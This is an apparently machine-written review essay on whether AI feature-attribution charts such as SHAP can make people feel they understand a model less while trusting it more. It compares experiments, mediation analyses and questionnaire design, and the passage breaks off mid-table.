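Truss and colleagues found the same combination when they added text to charts. In their experiment, 128 people rated explanation charts from seven situations, some with only the chart and some with an account of it by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that worked from an image of the chart. The charts came from five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. The text raised stated understanding by 0.35 points and stated trust by 0.26 points on the same five-point scale. Ratings rose in all seven situations, by about as much for local explanations as for global ones, and most for people who had seen the fewest such charts before.

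Truss and colleagues then asked how much of the rise in trust came about because people felt they understood more. To answer this, they used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into two routes:

$$\text{total effect on trust} = a \times b + c'$$

Here $a$ is how much the text raises stated understanding, and $b$ is how much trust rises with each extra point of stated understanding. Their product is the indirect effect, the part of the text's effect on trust that comes through stated understanding. The direct effect, $c'$, is the rest of the text's effect on trust, such as people trusting an AI more because it communicates in good English.

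In this experiment, $a$ is 0.35 and the total effect is 0.26. If, for illustration, each extra point of stated understanding raised trust by half a point, the indirect effect would be 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.18 points, and the other 0.08 or so would not come through understanding. For understanding to account for the whole rise in trust, each extra point of it would have to raise trust by 0.74 points.

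Truss and colleagues report an indirect effect through stated understanding. This is plausible, but they varied only the text, and they acknowledge that they neither manipulated people's understanding separately nor tested it. As in the signature experiment, a general liking for what people saw could have raised both ratings.

Under the same equation, the claimed divergence requires attributions to have a direct effect on trust that outweighs their indirect effect through understanding. Suppose attributions lower an officer's stated understanding by 0.3 points, and each point of understanding adds half a point of trust. The indirect effect is then −0.15, so her trust can rise only if attributions also increase it by more than 0.15 points in some way that doesn't depend on her feeling that she understands. The divergence is therefore possible even if people don't prefer models they find confusing.

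Some evidence suggests that explanations can have a direct effect of this size on trust. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, trust rose by 0.39 points and stated understanding by only 0.17. If understanding accounted for the whole rise in trust, each extra point of understanding would have had to add 2.3 points of trust, which is hard to believe. Most of the extra trust probably had another source. However, the explanations in that study were rules and examples, and attribution charts might not have the same effect.

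### When people understand an unfair model

Understanding and trust can also diverge in the other direction. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports a series of surveys in which 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, looked at a model's recommendations for seven loan applicants. The model used five facts about each applicant, including sex, and favoured men. Every participant saw explanations, but the display varied from survey to survey. For example, some people saw SHAP or LIME charts, and others saw curves showing how the prediction would change if one input changed.

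After each applicant, people answered questions with right answers about the model, such as which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards a refusal. This counts as tested understanding, although in most of the displays people could read the answers off the chart. They also rated how much they trusted the model to make decisions about themselves and others, and said whether they thought it was fair.

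People who scored higher on the test of understanding trusted the model less, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers' mediation analysis suggests this was because they perceived more bias. Each extra point on the test went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, giving an indirect effect of −0.63. The direct effect of understanding was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. People who could read the chart noticed that the model was using an applicant's sex, and this seems to have lowered their trust.

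These are correlations, so the researchers ran three further experiments, each comparing two versions of a display or model. The table gives the change in standard deviations:

| What changed | Tested understanding | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers to curves that had left people to work out each input's effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
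| Making the display more complicated, so that the bias was less obvious | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second and third experiments are consistent with perceived bias driving trust, because trust rose in both while understanding hardly changed. The third also shows a risk, since a busier screen was enough to make people trust the model a bit more even though it was as unfair as before.

The results are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports p < 0.001 for all three changes in trust, but each version had only about 75 participants. With two groups of that size, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations would normally give a p-value of about 0.11, and a difference of 0.20 would give about 0.22. The analysis probably counted each person's seven answers as if they came from seven people. By the same rough check, the effects of the fairer model on trust (p = 0.008) and of the added numbers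 on understanding are still significant. In the first experiment, the researchers also reused answers from an earlier survey for one of the two versions, so participants were not randomly assigned.

In the first experiment, people who saw the vaguer curves understood the model less and trusted it more than people who saw the numbers. This looks much like the claim that the feeling of understanding can fall while trust rises. A loan company with an unfair model could get its loan officers to trust the model more by giving them a worse explanation.

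But this concerns tested understanding, and the claim is about how well people feel they understand. The researchers did ask people how well they understood the model, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with test scores. The two published correlations don't establish whether people who felt they understood the model trusted it more or less, because the correlation between felt understanding and trust could lie anywhere between about −1 and +0.81. No participants saw the model's recommendations without an explanation, so the experiments also can't show whether a poor explanation produces more trust than none.

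Participants who expected the model to give them a loan, or who thought it would be right to refuse them one, also trusted it more than others did, by 1.26 standard deviations. This difference is several times the effect of any change to the display. Applicants may therefore react to explanations quite differently from loan officers, who don't stand to gain or lose a loan.

### The results side by side

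The studies below differ much more on trust than on stated understanding, which rarely falls when people get an explanation. In Papenmeier's row, stated understanding and trust both fell when random words replaced truthful highlighting. Reliance clearly rose in only two rows, Papenmeier's and Hunsicker and colleagues', and stated trust fell in one and stayed the same in the other. A dash means the row has no result for that outcome.

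| Study | Comparison | Stated understanding | Tested understanding | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | LIME chart or prediction alone, without outcome feedback | Ease of understanding above 4 out of 5 in both groups | – | – | Up 0.13 and 0.14 standard deviations, neither significant |
| Papenmeier | Truthful, random or no word highlighting | Lower with random than with truthful words (76% classifier) | – | Highest with no highlighting (97% classifier) | Higher with truthful highlighting than with none (97% classifier) |
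| Hamm and colleagues | SHAP or verdict alone | Up 0.34 out of 7, not significant | – | No change | – |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Attribution-style chart or score alone | Up 0.46 out of 5 | – | No change | Up when the score was too low |
| Matschak and colleagues | SHAP or advice alone | Up (rated transparency) | – | Rated competence up 0.3 out of 7, not significant | 0.3 more harmful switches over 12 cars, not significant |
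| Röber and colleagues | SHAP or prediction alone | – | No change | – | No change |
| *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* | Rules or examples, or recommendation alone | Up 0.17 | – | Up 0.39 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Meal adviser with written reasons, or people's usual AI | Clarity up 0.67 out of 7, if the printed scale is right | – | Down 0.28 out of 7, not significant | – |
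| Truss and colleagues | Chart with text or chart alone | Up 0.35 out of 5 | – | Up 0.26 out of 5 | – |
| *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* | Curves with or without numbers, for an unfair model | – | Up 0.68 standard deviations | Down 0.26 standard deviations | – |

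## Why people may feel they understand less and trust more

No experiment has shown attributions lowering stated understanding while raising trust, so explanations of the effect are largely predictions. The argument that it could happen has three premises:

1. "How well do I understand this model?" and "How far do I trust it?" are different questions.
2. People use different evidence to answer them.
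3. An attribution chart can give people evidence that lowers their answer about understanding and raises their answer about trust.

If all of this is true, a loan officer who looks at a SHAP chart could reasonably decide that the model is both more complicated and better than she had thought. Similarly, a passenger who sees the rows of switches in a cockpit may feel that she understands flying less than before and still trust the pilot more.

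### Different questions, overlapping evidence

Matschak and colleagues asked people about understanding with statements such as "It was easy for me to understand the inner workings of this AI", and about trust with statements such as "The AI is competent in providing car price estimations". A statistical model that treated understanding and trust as separate attitudes fitted people's answers much better than one that treated them as one.

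The answers about trust and understanding still had a correlation of 0.77. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, this correlation puts about 22% of people above average on one and below average on the other. So it isn't rare for someone to trust an AI more than most people do but feel they understand it less. But this is a difference between people, while the claim is that a chart moves one person's two ratings in opposite directions.

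An officer can trust a model because of its record or the reputation of the company that sells it, neither of which shows how the model works. But people also seem to trust things because they feel they understand them. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) studied a hospital service that mixes drugs for infusions. In one of their experiments, 130 people imagined they had an infected wound and read that either pharmacists or AI robots would prepare their medicine. On seven-point scales, people trusted the pharmacists more (5.75 against 4.78) and felt they understood them better (5.24 against 4.41).

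On three questions about how the medicine is prepared, people averaged 1.14 correct answers for the pharmacists and 0.95 for the robots, and guessing would have given them 1. They understood neither, but they felt they understood the pharmacists. According to the mediation analysis, this feeling accounted for 0.61 points of the gap in trust, and something else accounted for the other 0.38. These figures are rough because the analysis relies on correlations. Still, they suggest that a fall in felt understanding would lower trust too, unless the chart also raised trust in some other way.

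The SHAP bars in Matschak and colleagues' experiment show no sign of raising trust more than the feeling of understanding. Seeing the bars had a correlation of 0.23 with how transparent people found the AI, but only 0.10 with how competent they found it. If the bars changed people's views of its competence only by making it feel more transparent, the second correlation should be about 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.18. The shortfall could be chance (a rough calculation gives p = 0.06), but if the bars did more for trust than for understanding, the correlation should have been above 0.18.

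### Thinking about how it works instead of what it does

Someone who says she understands staplers may mean that she can staple paper or that she knows what the spring does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, by Jeffrey Zemla and Daniel Corral, reports two experiments on what happens when people's attention shifts from how to use a device to how it works.

In the first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood how each of 41 devices works, on a seven-point scale. Half saw a photograph of each device as a whole, such as a closed stapler, and the others saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 with the whole device and 4.22 with the parts, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings were lower with the parts for every device except the spray bottle.

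A loan officer who sees only a risk score of "50%" may rate her understanding by whether she knows what the score is for and what to do when it is high. Once she sees bars showing how payment history and job tenure affected the score, she may ask herself how the model combines them, and rate her understanding lower because she doesn't know.

The photographs directed people's attention, but they also showed parts that people may never have seen. Zemla and Corral therefore ran a second experiment without pictures, in which 381 students rated the same devices. Before each rating, some students judged whether a statement about an unrelated mechanism was true, for example that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged statements about what things such as alarm clocks are for, and a control group judged nothing. The average ratings were 4.84 after statements about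 mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about purposes and 5.11 in the control group.

That is a fall of about 0.15 standard deviations, which is statistically significant (p = 0.03 compared with the statements about purposes) but less than a quarter of the fall in the first experiment. The control group's ratings suggest that people normally think about what a device does when they rate their understanding of it. The effect is small, so a shift of attention alone probably doesn't lower ratings much, although a photograph may be a stronger reminder of mechanism than a quiz question.

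Even the small effect could have another explanation. The statements about mechanisms were harder, so they may have lowered people's confidence in general, much as explaining something unrelated did in the experiments by Meyers et al. Zemla and Corral defend their own account by pointing out that the devices with larger falls in one experiment tended to have larger falls in the other (a correlation of 0.32).

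There is also evidence that this doesn't carry over to explanations of AI. *Explaining how algorithms work reduces consumers' concerns* (2022) reports four online experiments in which detailed explanations of an algorithm's mechanism made people worry less about data collection. People's sense of understanding the algorithm helped to account for the effect, which implies that the explanations increased that sense. The results are compatible, because a picture of a dismantled stapler makes people wonder how the parts work together without explaining it, while a good account of the mechanism does explain it. An attribution chart falls in between, because it shows the officer which inputs mattered for this applicant but not how the model combines them.

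### Finding out how much there is to know

A chart can also lower an officer's rating by listing inputs she had never thought of. Suppose she believes the model uses four facts about each applicant and feels she knows how it treats three of them. Then she gets charts that list eleven inputs, studies them, and works out how the model treats three more.

| | Inputs she understands | Inputs she thinks there are | Share she feels she understands | Share she really understands |
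|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the charts | 3 | 4 | 75% | 27% |
| After the charts | 6 | 11 | 55% | 55% |

The officer knows twice as much as before, but if she rates herself by the share of the model she understands, her rating falls to an accurate level. Her old rating was too high because she underestimated how much there was to know.

In general, suppose she understands $k$ of the $n$ inputs she believes in, and the charts teach her $a$ more while revealing $b$ new ones. Her share falls when

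$$\frac{a}{b} < \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $a/b$ is 3/7, or 43%, and $k/n$ is 75%. A colleague who had guessed that the model used 20 inputs, and felt that she understood three of them, would start at 15% and rise to 55% after seeing the same charts. The effect should therefore depend on what people believed beforehand. Officers with a neat theory of the model should lower their ratings, while newcomers who expected a baffling one should raise theirs. An experiment that averages the two groups could therefore find no change.

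This may be the most convincing reason to expect a fall in felt understanding, but the numbers are invented and the evidence is indirect. Zemla and Corral acknowledge that unfamiliar parts could explain their photograph result. Nobody seems to have asked people how many inputs they think a model has, shown them an attribution chart, and checked whether those who were surprised lowered their ratings of their own understanding. It is also a guess that people base those ratings on the share they understand rather than the amount.

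Researchers may have made the effect hard to see by using short charts. Matschak and colleagues limited the number of inputs in their SHAP charts to avoid overloading people, and the charts in the job-applicant experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues had only five bars. A short chart hides how much the officer doesn't know, which could be part of why stated understanding rose in both experiments.

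### Charts that are hard to read

The simplest reason for a lower rating is that the chart confuses people. Truss and colleagues give the example of the SHAP "beeswarm" plot, a global summary that uses position and colour to show how important each input is, whether it raises or lowers the prediction, by how much, and how the cases are distributed. Zemla and Corral note that people judge their understanding within seconds, from cues such as how familiar something is and how easily they can take it in. A reader who struggles with a plot may therefore mistake her confusion about it for a failure to understand the model.

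Truss and colleagues added text to charts, and it helped newcomers most, as one would expect if the charts alone were hard to read. But every group saw a chart, so this doesn't show that a hard-to-read chart makes people say they understand less.

Confusing charts also seem unlikely to raise trust, since trust rose along with understanding when the text made the charts easier to read. They would raise trust only if people took their own confusion as a good sign, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that overly complex explanations can make people distrust AI outputs that would have helped them.

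### Faith in numbers

Some people apparently feel they understand an AI model less but trust it more. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a case study in which people with and without a background in AI saw explanations of an AI agent's actions. The explanations were sentences that gave a reason, sentences that gave none, or bare Q-values, which are numerical estimates by the agent of how much reward each possible action will eventually bring.

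People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers more than they should have. Those with a background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. Those without one thought the agent must be intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

This is the only proposed cause in which a single experience makes people feel they understand less and think more highly of the AI. If it were common and strong, it would be enough to support the claim. But the evidence is a few people's remarks. The paper attributes the idea that incomprehensible numbers signal intelligence to two participants, and those numbers were Q-values, not feature attributions. People can also think an AI is clever without trusting it to decide about a loan.

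Experiments with attribution charts suggest that the effect on trust is weak on average, if it exists. SHAP made no difference to stated trust in Hamm and colleagues' signature experiment, and neither did the bars in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment. However, the signature experiment used coloured pixels, so it is a weak test of how numbers affect trust.

### The presence of an explanation

People may also trust a model more just because it comes with an explanation. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining the Unexplainable* with a system that made random predictions and so had no reasoning to explain. It predicted whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. The researchers chose cases that were hard to judge and on which the system was right half the time.

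The 162 participants each handled eight cases. For each one, they gave an answer and said how confident they were, saw the system's prediction, and then kept or changed their answer. In half of the conditions, they also saw an explanation that an algorithm had built to make the random prediction look as justified as possible. For example, participants might read that 86% of people with similar values for the listed features were also at low risk. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the algorithm instead listed features whose values would have to differ for the prediction to change.

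People who saw explanations trusted the system more. Compared with people who saw none, they had 2.7 times the odds of giving a higher rating to "I trust the system" (95% interval 1.4 to 5.3) and twice the odds of giving a higher rating to letting it label the remaining cases alone. They also switched to its answer more often when it contradicted them. Among people with no confidence in their first answer, an estimated 87% switched with explanations and 71% without. Among confident people, the estimates were 14% and 10%.

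This is good evidence that a misleading explanation can raise both stated trust and reliance, but weaker evidence that the mere presence of an explanation does so, because these explanations had content. The 86% figure came from real records, and someone who believed it had some reason to change her answer. To isolate the effect of presence, researchers would need a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information about the decision. Sadeghi and colleagues also did not measure stated understanding, so the experiment can't show whether people felt they understood less as their trust rose.

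### When a plausible chart is a reason to trust

It can be reasonable to trust a model more after seeing a plausible chart, even without understanding the model any better. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is reliable. She believes that a reliable model produces a plausible-looking chart with probability 0.8, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. Then she sees a plausible chart. Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

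$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{plausible chart}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.48}{0.68} \approx 0.71$$

Her belief in the model rises from 60% to about 71%. If the same charts showed her eleven inputs instead of four, her sense of understanding has fallen from 75% to 55%. Both changes are sensible responses to what she saw, so this pattern can arise without anyone reasoning badly.

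By the same calculation, a chart that looks implausible should lower the officer's belief to 0.12/0.32, or about 38%. Sadeghi and colleagues mention an experiment in which people trusted a classifier less after an explanation showed that it recognised wolves by the snow in the background. By the officer's numbers, she will see a plausible chart 68% of the time and an implausible one 32% of the time, so her average belief after seeing a chart is 0.68 × 0.71 + 0.32 × 0.38, which is the 60% she started with. Someone who reasons this way can't expect charts to raise her trust on average.

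If charts do raise average trust in an experiment, then either the model is better than people expected, or plausible charts are more common than they assumed. The second was clearly true of Sadeghi and colleagues' system, whose algorithm produced a persuasive explanation for nearly any prediction. A plausible explanation was therefore no evidence of reliability, and people should have stayed at 60%. SHAP is less extreme. It produces a tidy chart for any model, but whether the bars make sense depends partly on the model. An officer may therefore be right to be impressed when the right inputs have the longest bars, but not merely because the chart is tidy.

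### Agreement with what people already think

Most people judge whether attribution bars make sense by how well they match their own opinion. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* argues that explanations that clash with people's own understanding of a problem may put them off a system that would have helped them.

People can become much more confident in their answer when a prediction agrees with it. In Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment, when the random prediction happened to match a person's first answer, the odds of greater confidence in the final answer were 9.9 times as high (95% interval 6.7 to 14.6). Adding an explanation only doubled those odds. The researchers had expected explanations to strengthen the effect of agreement, but found no significant evidence that they did.

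These figures don't quite support the claim, because they measure people's confidence in their own answers rather than their trust in the system. They also concern agreement with the prediction, while people who see an attribution chart can also agree or disagree with the reasons it shows.

People who agree with the model's reasons would probably say they understand it better as well as trust it more, as may have happened in Wang and Yin's reoffending task. For trust to rise while felt understanding falls, the chart would have to confirm an officer's view of which inputs matter most and also list others she can't account for. She could then think that the model gives the most weight to the right inputs but is more complicated than she had realized.

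### The effort of checking

People can follow a model's advice more often without trusting the model more, because checking the advice takes work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time.

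Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's proposed path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could catch the mistake. The results fit the idea that people respond to effort and reward:

- With only a suggestion, people followed wrong advice more often in medium mazes than in easy ones.
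- The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work, but made no clear difference in the easier ones.
- People who had to follow a written list of moves overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path.
- Overreliance was lower when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In the hardest mazes, using blue to mark the part of the path beyond the wall reduced overreliance to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

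The written lists are also a test of whether an explanation persuades people just by being present. The lists were accurate but tedious to check, so if presence were enough, people who saw them should have followed wrong advice more often than people who saw no explanation. An exploratory analysis found no such difference at any level of difficulty. This conflicts with the simplest reading of Sadeghi and colleagues' result. A list of moves may look less impressive than a statistic about similar patients, or people may ignore a list that they find too tedious to follow.

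SHAP bars are harder to check than either kind of path. An officer can see a line cross a wall, but nothing on her screen shows whether +15 for a missed payment is a good reason to expect default. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves caution that SHAP gives people only a rough idea of a model and doesn't necessarily tell them whether a prediction is right. If checking the bars takes about as much work as judging the file herself, the effort account predicts that she will rely on the model about as much as she would without them, which is roughly what most experiments with attributions have found. The effort account explains why charts fail to reduce overreliance, but an increase would need another cause.

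The chart may also make the work seem harder. If people rely on an AI more in difficult mazes, a loan officer who learns that eleven factors matter for a loan may decide that the judgement is beyond her and leave it to the model. She would then rely on the model more because she felt she understood less, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Being swayed by charts one hardly reads

Many people don't try to check explanations. In the student-dropout experiment of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. Inside one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of people missed it.

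People read more than that last figure suggests. The instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed, and the researchers concede they hid it too well. People spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't, so they seem to look for reasons mainly when the AI surprises them.

People's decisions still changed. When the AI contradicted them, the estimated odds of switching to its answer were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart of SHAP values as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with a text that gave the same information. People who spent longer on the second decision were not significantly more or less likely to switch. The chart seems to have persuaded people without their reading it closely, which would fit the idea that an explanation's presence alone can have an effect.

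The estimate for bar charts is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 20.7. The researchers also collected the data for bar charts and text in a later round than the data for no explanation, after replacing a simulated AI with a real model of the same accuracy. So they didn't randomly assign people to see either a bar chart or no explanation, and some of the difference could come from the change of model.

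Skimming also makes it less likely that one person will trust the model more and feel she understands it less. An officer who barely looks at a chart may be reassured that one exists, but she won't learn from it that her theory of the model was wrong. The presence of an explanation may therefore raise trust in some people while its contents lower stated understanding in others. The exception would be a chart so long that she could see at a glance that the model uses many features and that she can't account for most of them.

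### Evidence against a fall in understanding

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, also found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they merely believed they could get an explanation of it, even if they never read one. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and report that the false sense of understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The effect's size depended on the target of the explanation and on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

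Zemla and Corral describe a similar result outside AI. People who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident they could land one themselves, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

If a button marked "Why this score?" makes an officer feel that she understands the model before she presses it, the chart has to more than undo that gain for her rating of her understanding to fall below that of a colleague with no button. Ostinelli and colleagues thus offer a simpler account of unfounded reliance, in which people feel they understand more and rely more. This account fits the experiments on attributions better than the claim that felt understanding falls while trust rises.

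Another experiment in the study of the hospital service raises a different objection. In it, 130 people imagined that they had diarrhoea and needed an infusion. They rated how well they understood how the medicine would be prepared, described the process in as much detail as they could, and then rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.65 to 4.51 for pharmacists, the usual sign of an illusion of explanatory depth, but barely changed for AI robots, going from 3.30 to 3.27.

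Thinking hard about the mechanism did not lower people's ratings of the AI, apparently because they had never believed they understood it. The ratings could have fallen, since the scale started at 1. An officer who already regards the model as a black box probably has little confidence in their understanding to lose when they see a chart.

However, people in the moderated version of Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment did lower their ratings when they had to explain the model. The results could be reconciled if the charts first give people a feeling of understanding that they can later lose. If so, the feeling is more likely to fall after a few weeks of use, when an officer meets cases that don't fit her rules, than on the day the charts first appear. Almost all the experiments are much shorter than a few weeks.

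In the hospital study's last experiment, with 200 participants, a consent form explaining the service made people feel they understood the AI version much better. Those who read the form rated their understanding at 5.19, compared with 3.72 for those who read no form. For the pharmacist version, the difference was smaller and not significant (5.56 against 5.06). Gong and colleagues conclude that the form also increased trust in the AI, but they infer this from a mediation analysis and don't report how much people trusted it with and without the form. The form described a whole process, so it was closer to a global explanation than to a chart about one case.

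### Tested with attributions, or inferred

Researchers have tested few of these causes with real attribution charts, and none in a way that covers both ratings.

| Proposed cause | Expected effect | Main evidence | Tested with attributions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moves to the mechanism | Lower stated understanding | Photographs and quiz questions about household devices | No |
| The chart reveals unknown inputs | Lower stated understanding | Photographs of unfamiliar parts | No |
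| The display is hard to read | Lower stated understanding | Truss and colleagues' charts with and without text | Yes, but not against a prediction with no chart |
| An explanation is present | Higher trust and reliance | Sadeghi and colleagues' explanations of random predictions | Partly: SHAP has had no clear effect on stated trust, and nobody has separated its presence from its content |
| Faith in numbers | Higher trust | Remarks about an agent's Q-values | No |
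| Agreement with expectations | Higher trust | Greater confidence when a random prediction matched | Agreement with predictions, but not with bars |
| Checking takes effort | Overreliance stays high | Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes | Partly: people often skimmed SHAP bar charts, but nobody varied how hard the bars were to check |

The causes that would lower stated understanding are the least tested, yet the claim depends on them most, since other experiments already show that explanations can raise trust or reliance. If the pattern exists, it is most likely to appear among experienced officers who have a firm and overly simple theory of the model and who see long charts with familiar inputs at the top and unfamiliar ones below. Most experiments have instead shown short charts to newcomers for less than an hour.

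## Problems in measuring stated understanding

Even an experiment with experienced officers and long charts could mislead if it measured understanding poorly. An officer might rate her understanding of the model at 5 out of 7 before she gets SHAP bars and at 4 a month later. She may have become more confused. But her rating could also fall even though she had learned a good deal, if she read the question differently the second time or judged herself by a stricter standard.

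### Understanding of what?

Researchers ask about "understanding" in questions that concern quite different things:

| Source | Question or scale | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | "Having experienced the AI system, was it easy to understand?" | The system as people met it, including the screen |
| *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* | "How well did you understand the way this model makes decisions?" | The model's decisions in general |
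| The same surveys | "How easy was it for you to understand the model output?" | The output |
| The same surveys | How likely people would be to use the visualization to explain models to others | The display |
| *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* | "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." | One decision |
| Chromik and colleagues | A scale from knowing the inputs (1), through their relative importance (4), to how they interact (7) | The model |

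A loan officer could give different answers when asked whether they understand a decision and whether they understand the model. So if one experiment finds that feature-attribution charts raise stated understanding of a decision and another finds that they lower stated understanding of the model, both can be right.

Ahn and colleagues say they asked their question to confirm that people understood the charts. They report that nobody had difficulty, but their only evidence is the high group averages, which can't show this. A group would average 4.2 even if 20% of people answered 1, as long as the rest answered 5. High averages also leave scores less room to rise than to fall, since a group at 4.2 can rise by only 0.8 points but can fall by 3.2.

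In the surveys about the unfair model, the test covered one applicant at a time. Someone could read the answers off a chart and still correctly say that she doesn't know how the model makes decisions in general. The weak correlation between people's ratings and their test scores may therefore arise partly because the ratings and the test covered different things, not because people misjudged their own understanding.

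### A satisfaction scale that also asks about trust

Many researchers use a ready-made questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues. They define satisfaction as how far people feel that they understand the system, but only the first of their eight statements mentions understanding. The others are about whether the explanation

- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
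- tells people how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust it.

A total score can therefore rise while stated understanding falls. If a chart lowers an officer's answer on the first statement by one point and raises her answers on detail, completeness and accuracy by one point each, her total rises by two points. A researcher who reported only the total would conclude that the officer felt she understood the model better.

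The scale also can't show whether an explanation is better than none, because every statement is about the explanation, so people who saw only a risk score have nothing to rate.

The evidence that the scale works is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of AI researchers whether each draft statement belonged in the scale, and found reasonable agreement. They also had eight students and junior researchers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, but the difference wasn't significant by the usual threshold (p < 0.08). Eight statements worth up to 5 points each can total at most 40, so these volunteers must have used a different version of the scale. The bad explanations were also sparse and partly wrong, which made them much easier to tell from good ones than it is to tell whether a tidy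 SHAP chart has taught someone anything.

Small changes in wording can change what the scale measures. The first statement in the draft was about understanding the explanation, but in the final version it is about understanding the software from the explanation, which is a much bigger claim. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses another version, in which people agree that they "know" how the machine learner works. Nobody seems to have measured how much these changes matter, but in the experiment with zippers and air pumps, asking a more specific question had a larger effect than attribution charts usually have.

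Trust questionnaires have the opposite problem, because several of them ask about understanding. Hoffman and colleagues reprint one by Madsen and Gregor (2000) with 25 statements, five of which are about whether the system is understandable. Suppose charts lower an officer's answers to those five by one point each and raise her answers to the other twenty by a quarter of a point. Her average doesn't change at all:

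$$\frac{5 \times (-1) + 20 \times 0.25}{25} = 0$$

Her understanding fell and the rest of her trust rose, which is exactly the pattern in question, and the questionnaire would have hidden it.

### Knowing how it works and knowing what to do

People may also mean different things when they claim to understand. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, knowing that something is the case, from enabledness, knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. For example, most native English speakers have deep enabledness but shallow comprehension of when to say "I am reading" instead of "I read", because they can choose the right form but can't explain the rule.

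Similarly, a loan officer may notice that the model's scores for self-employed applicants are often wrong, and ask those applicants for bank statements, without knowing how the model combines its inputs. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

Questionnaires often mix knowing how a system works with knowing how to use it. One of Madsen and Gregor's understandability statements is that the respondent can use the system to make decisions, although they may not know exactly how it works. Strong agreement raises the respondent's understandability score, even though part of what they agree with is that they may not know exactly how the system works.

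This distinction suggests one way people could feel they understand a model less but trust it more. A chart of eleven inputs might convince an officer that she doesn't know how the model works, yet make her feel better able to use it, perhaps because it shows her which documents to check. If her trust depends on the second feeling, it could rise even as she gives a lower answer to "How well do you understand the model?" Nobody seems to have tested this with attributions. But as Buschmeier and colleagues point out, the two forms of understanding depend on each other, so a large gap between them may not last.

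People can wrongly feel able to act on an explanation, just as they can wrongly feel that they understand it. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* measured several such feelings separately and compared them with test results. Participants wrongly thought that Shapley explanations told them how to get a different outcome, and they overestimated how far they could generalise from those explanations to the rest of the model's behaviour.

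### When the standard changes

An officer's rating also depends on what she thinks full understanding would be. If seeing the charts changes her idea of full understanding, her ratings before and after are on different scales, even though the form has the same numbers both times. Researchers in education and health call this response shift.

One way to look for it is to ask people afterwards to rate their earlier understanding again. Suppose the officer gave herself a 5 before the charts and a 4 after them. Looking back, she says that she really deserved a 3 at the start. The plain difference is −1, but by her new standard she has improved by 1:

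$$\underbrace{4 - 5}_{\text{plain difference } -1} = \underbrace{(4 - 3)}_{\text{adjusted change } +1} + \underbrace{(3 - 5)}_{\text{response shift } -2}$$

The officer who thought the model had four inputs and then discovered it had eleven is an example of this. Her rating of her own understanding fell from 75% to 55%. Looking back, she would rate her earlier understanding at only 27% by her new standard, so she has gained 28 points.

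The adjusted figure can also be wrong. People can't revisit their earlier state of mind, so they may infer it from how much they think they must have learned. Someone who has spent an hour studying charts may not want to think the hour was wasted, and she may also guess that the researcher hopes for an improvement. The easiest way for her to report one is to lower her estimate of how much she understood at the start.

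A control group can reveal some of this. Suppose another group of officers works on the same files without charts, and the average ratings are:

| | Before | After | Looking back | Plain difference | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
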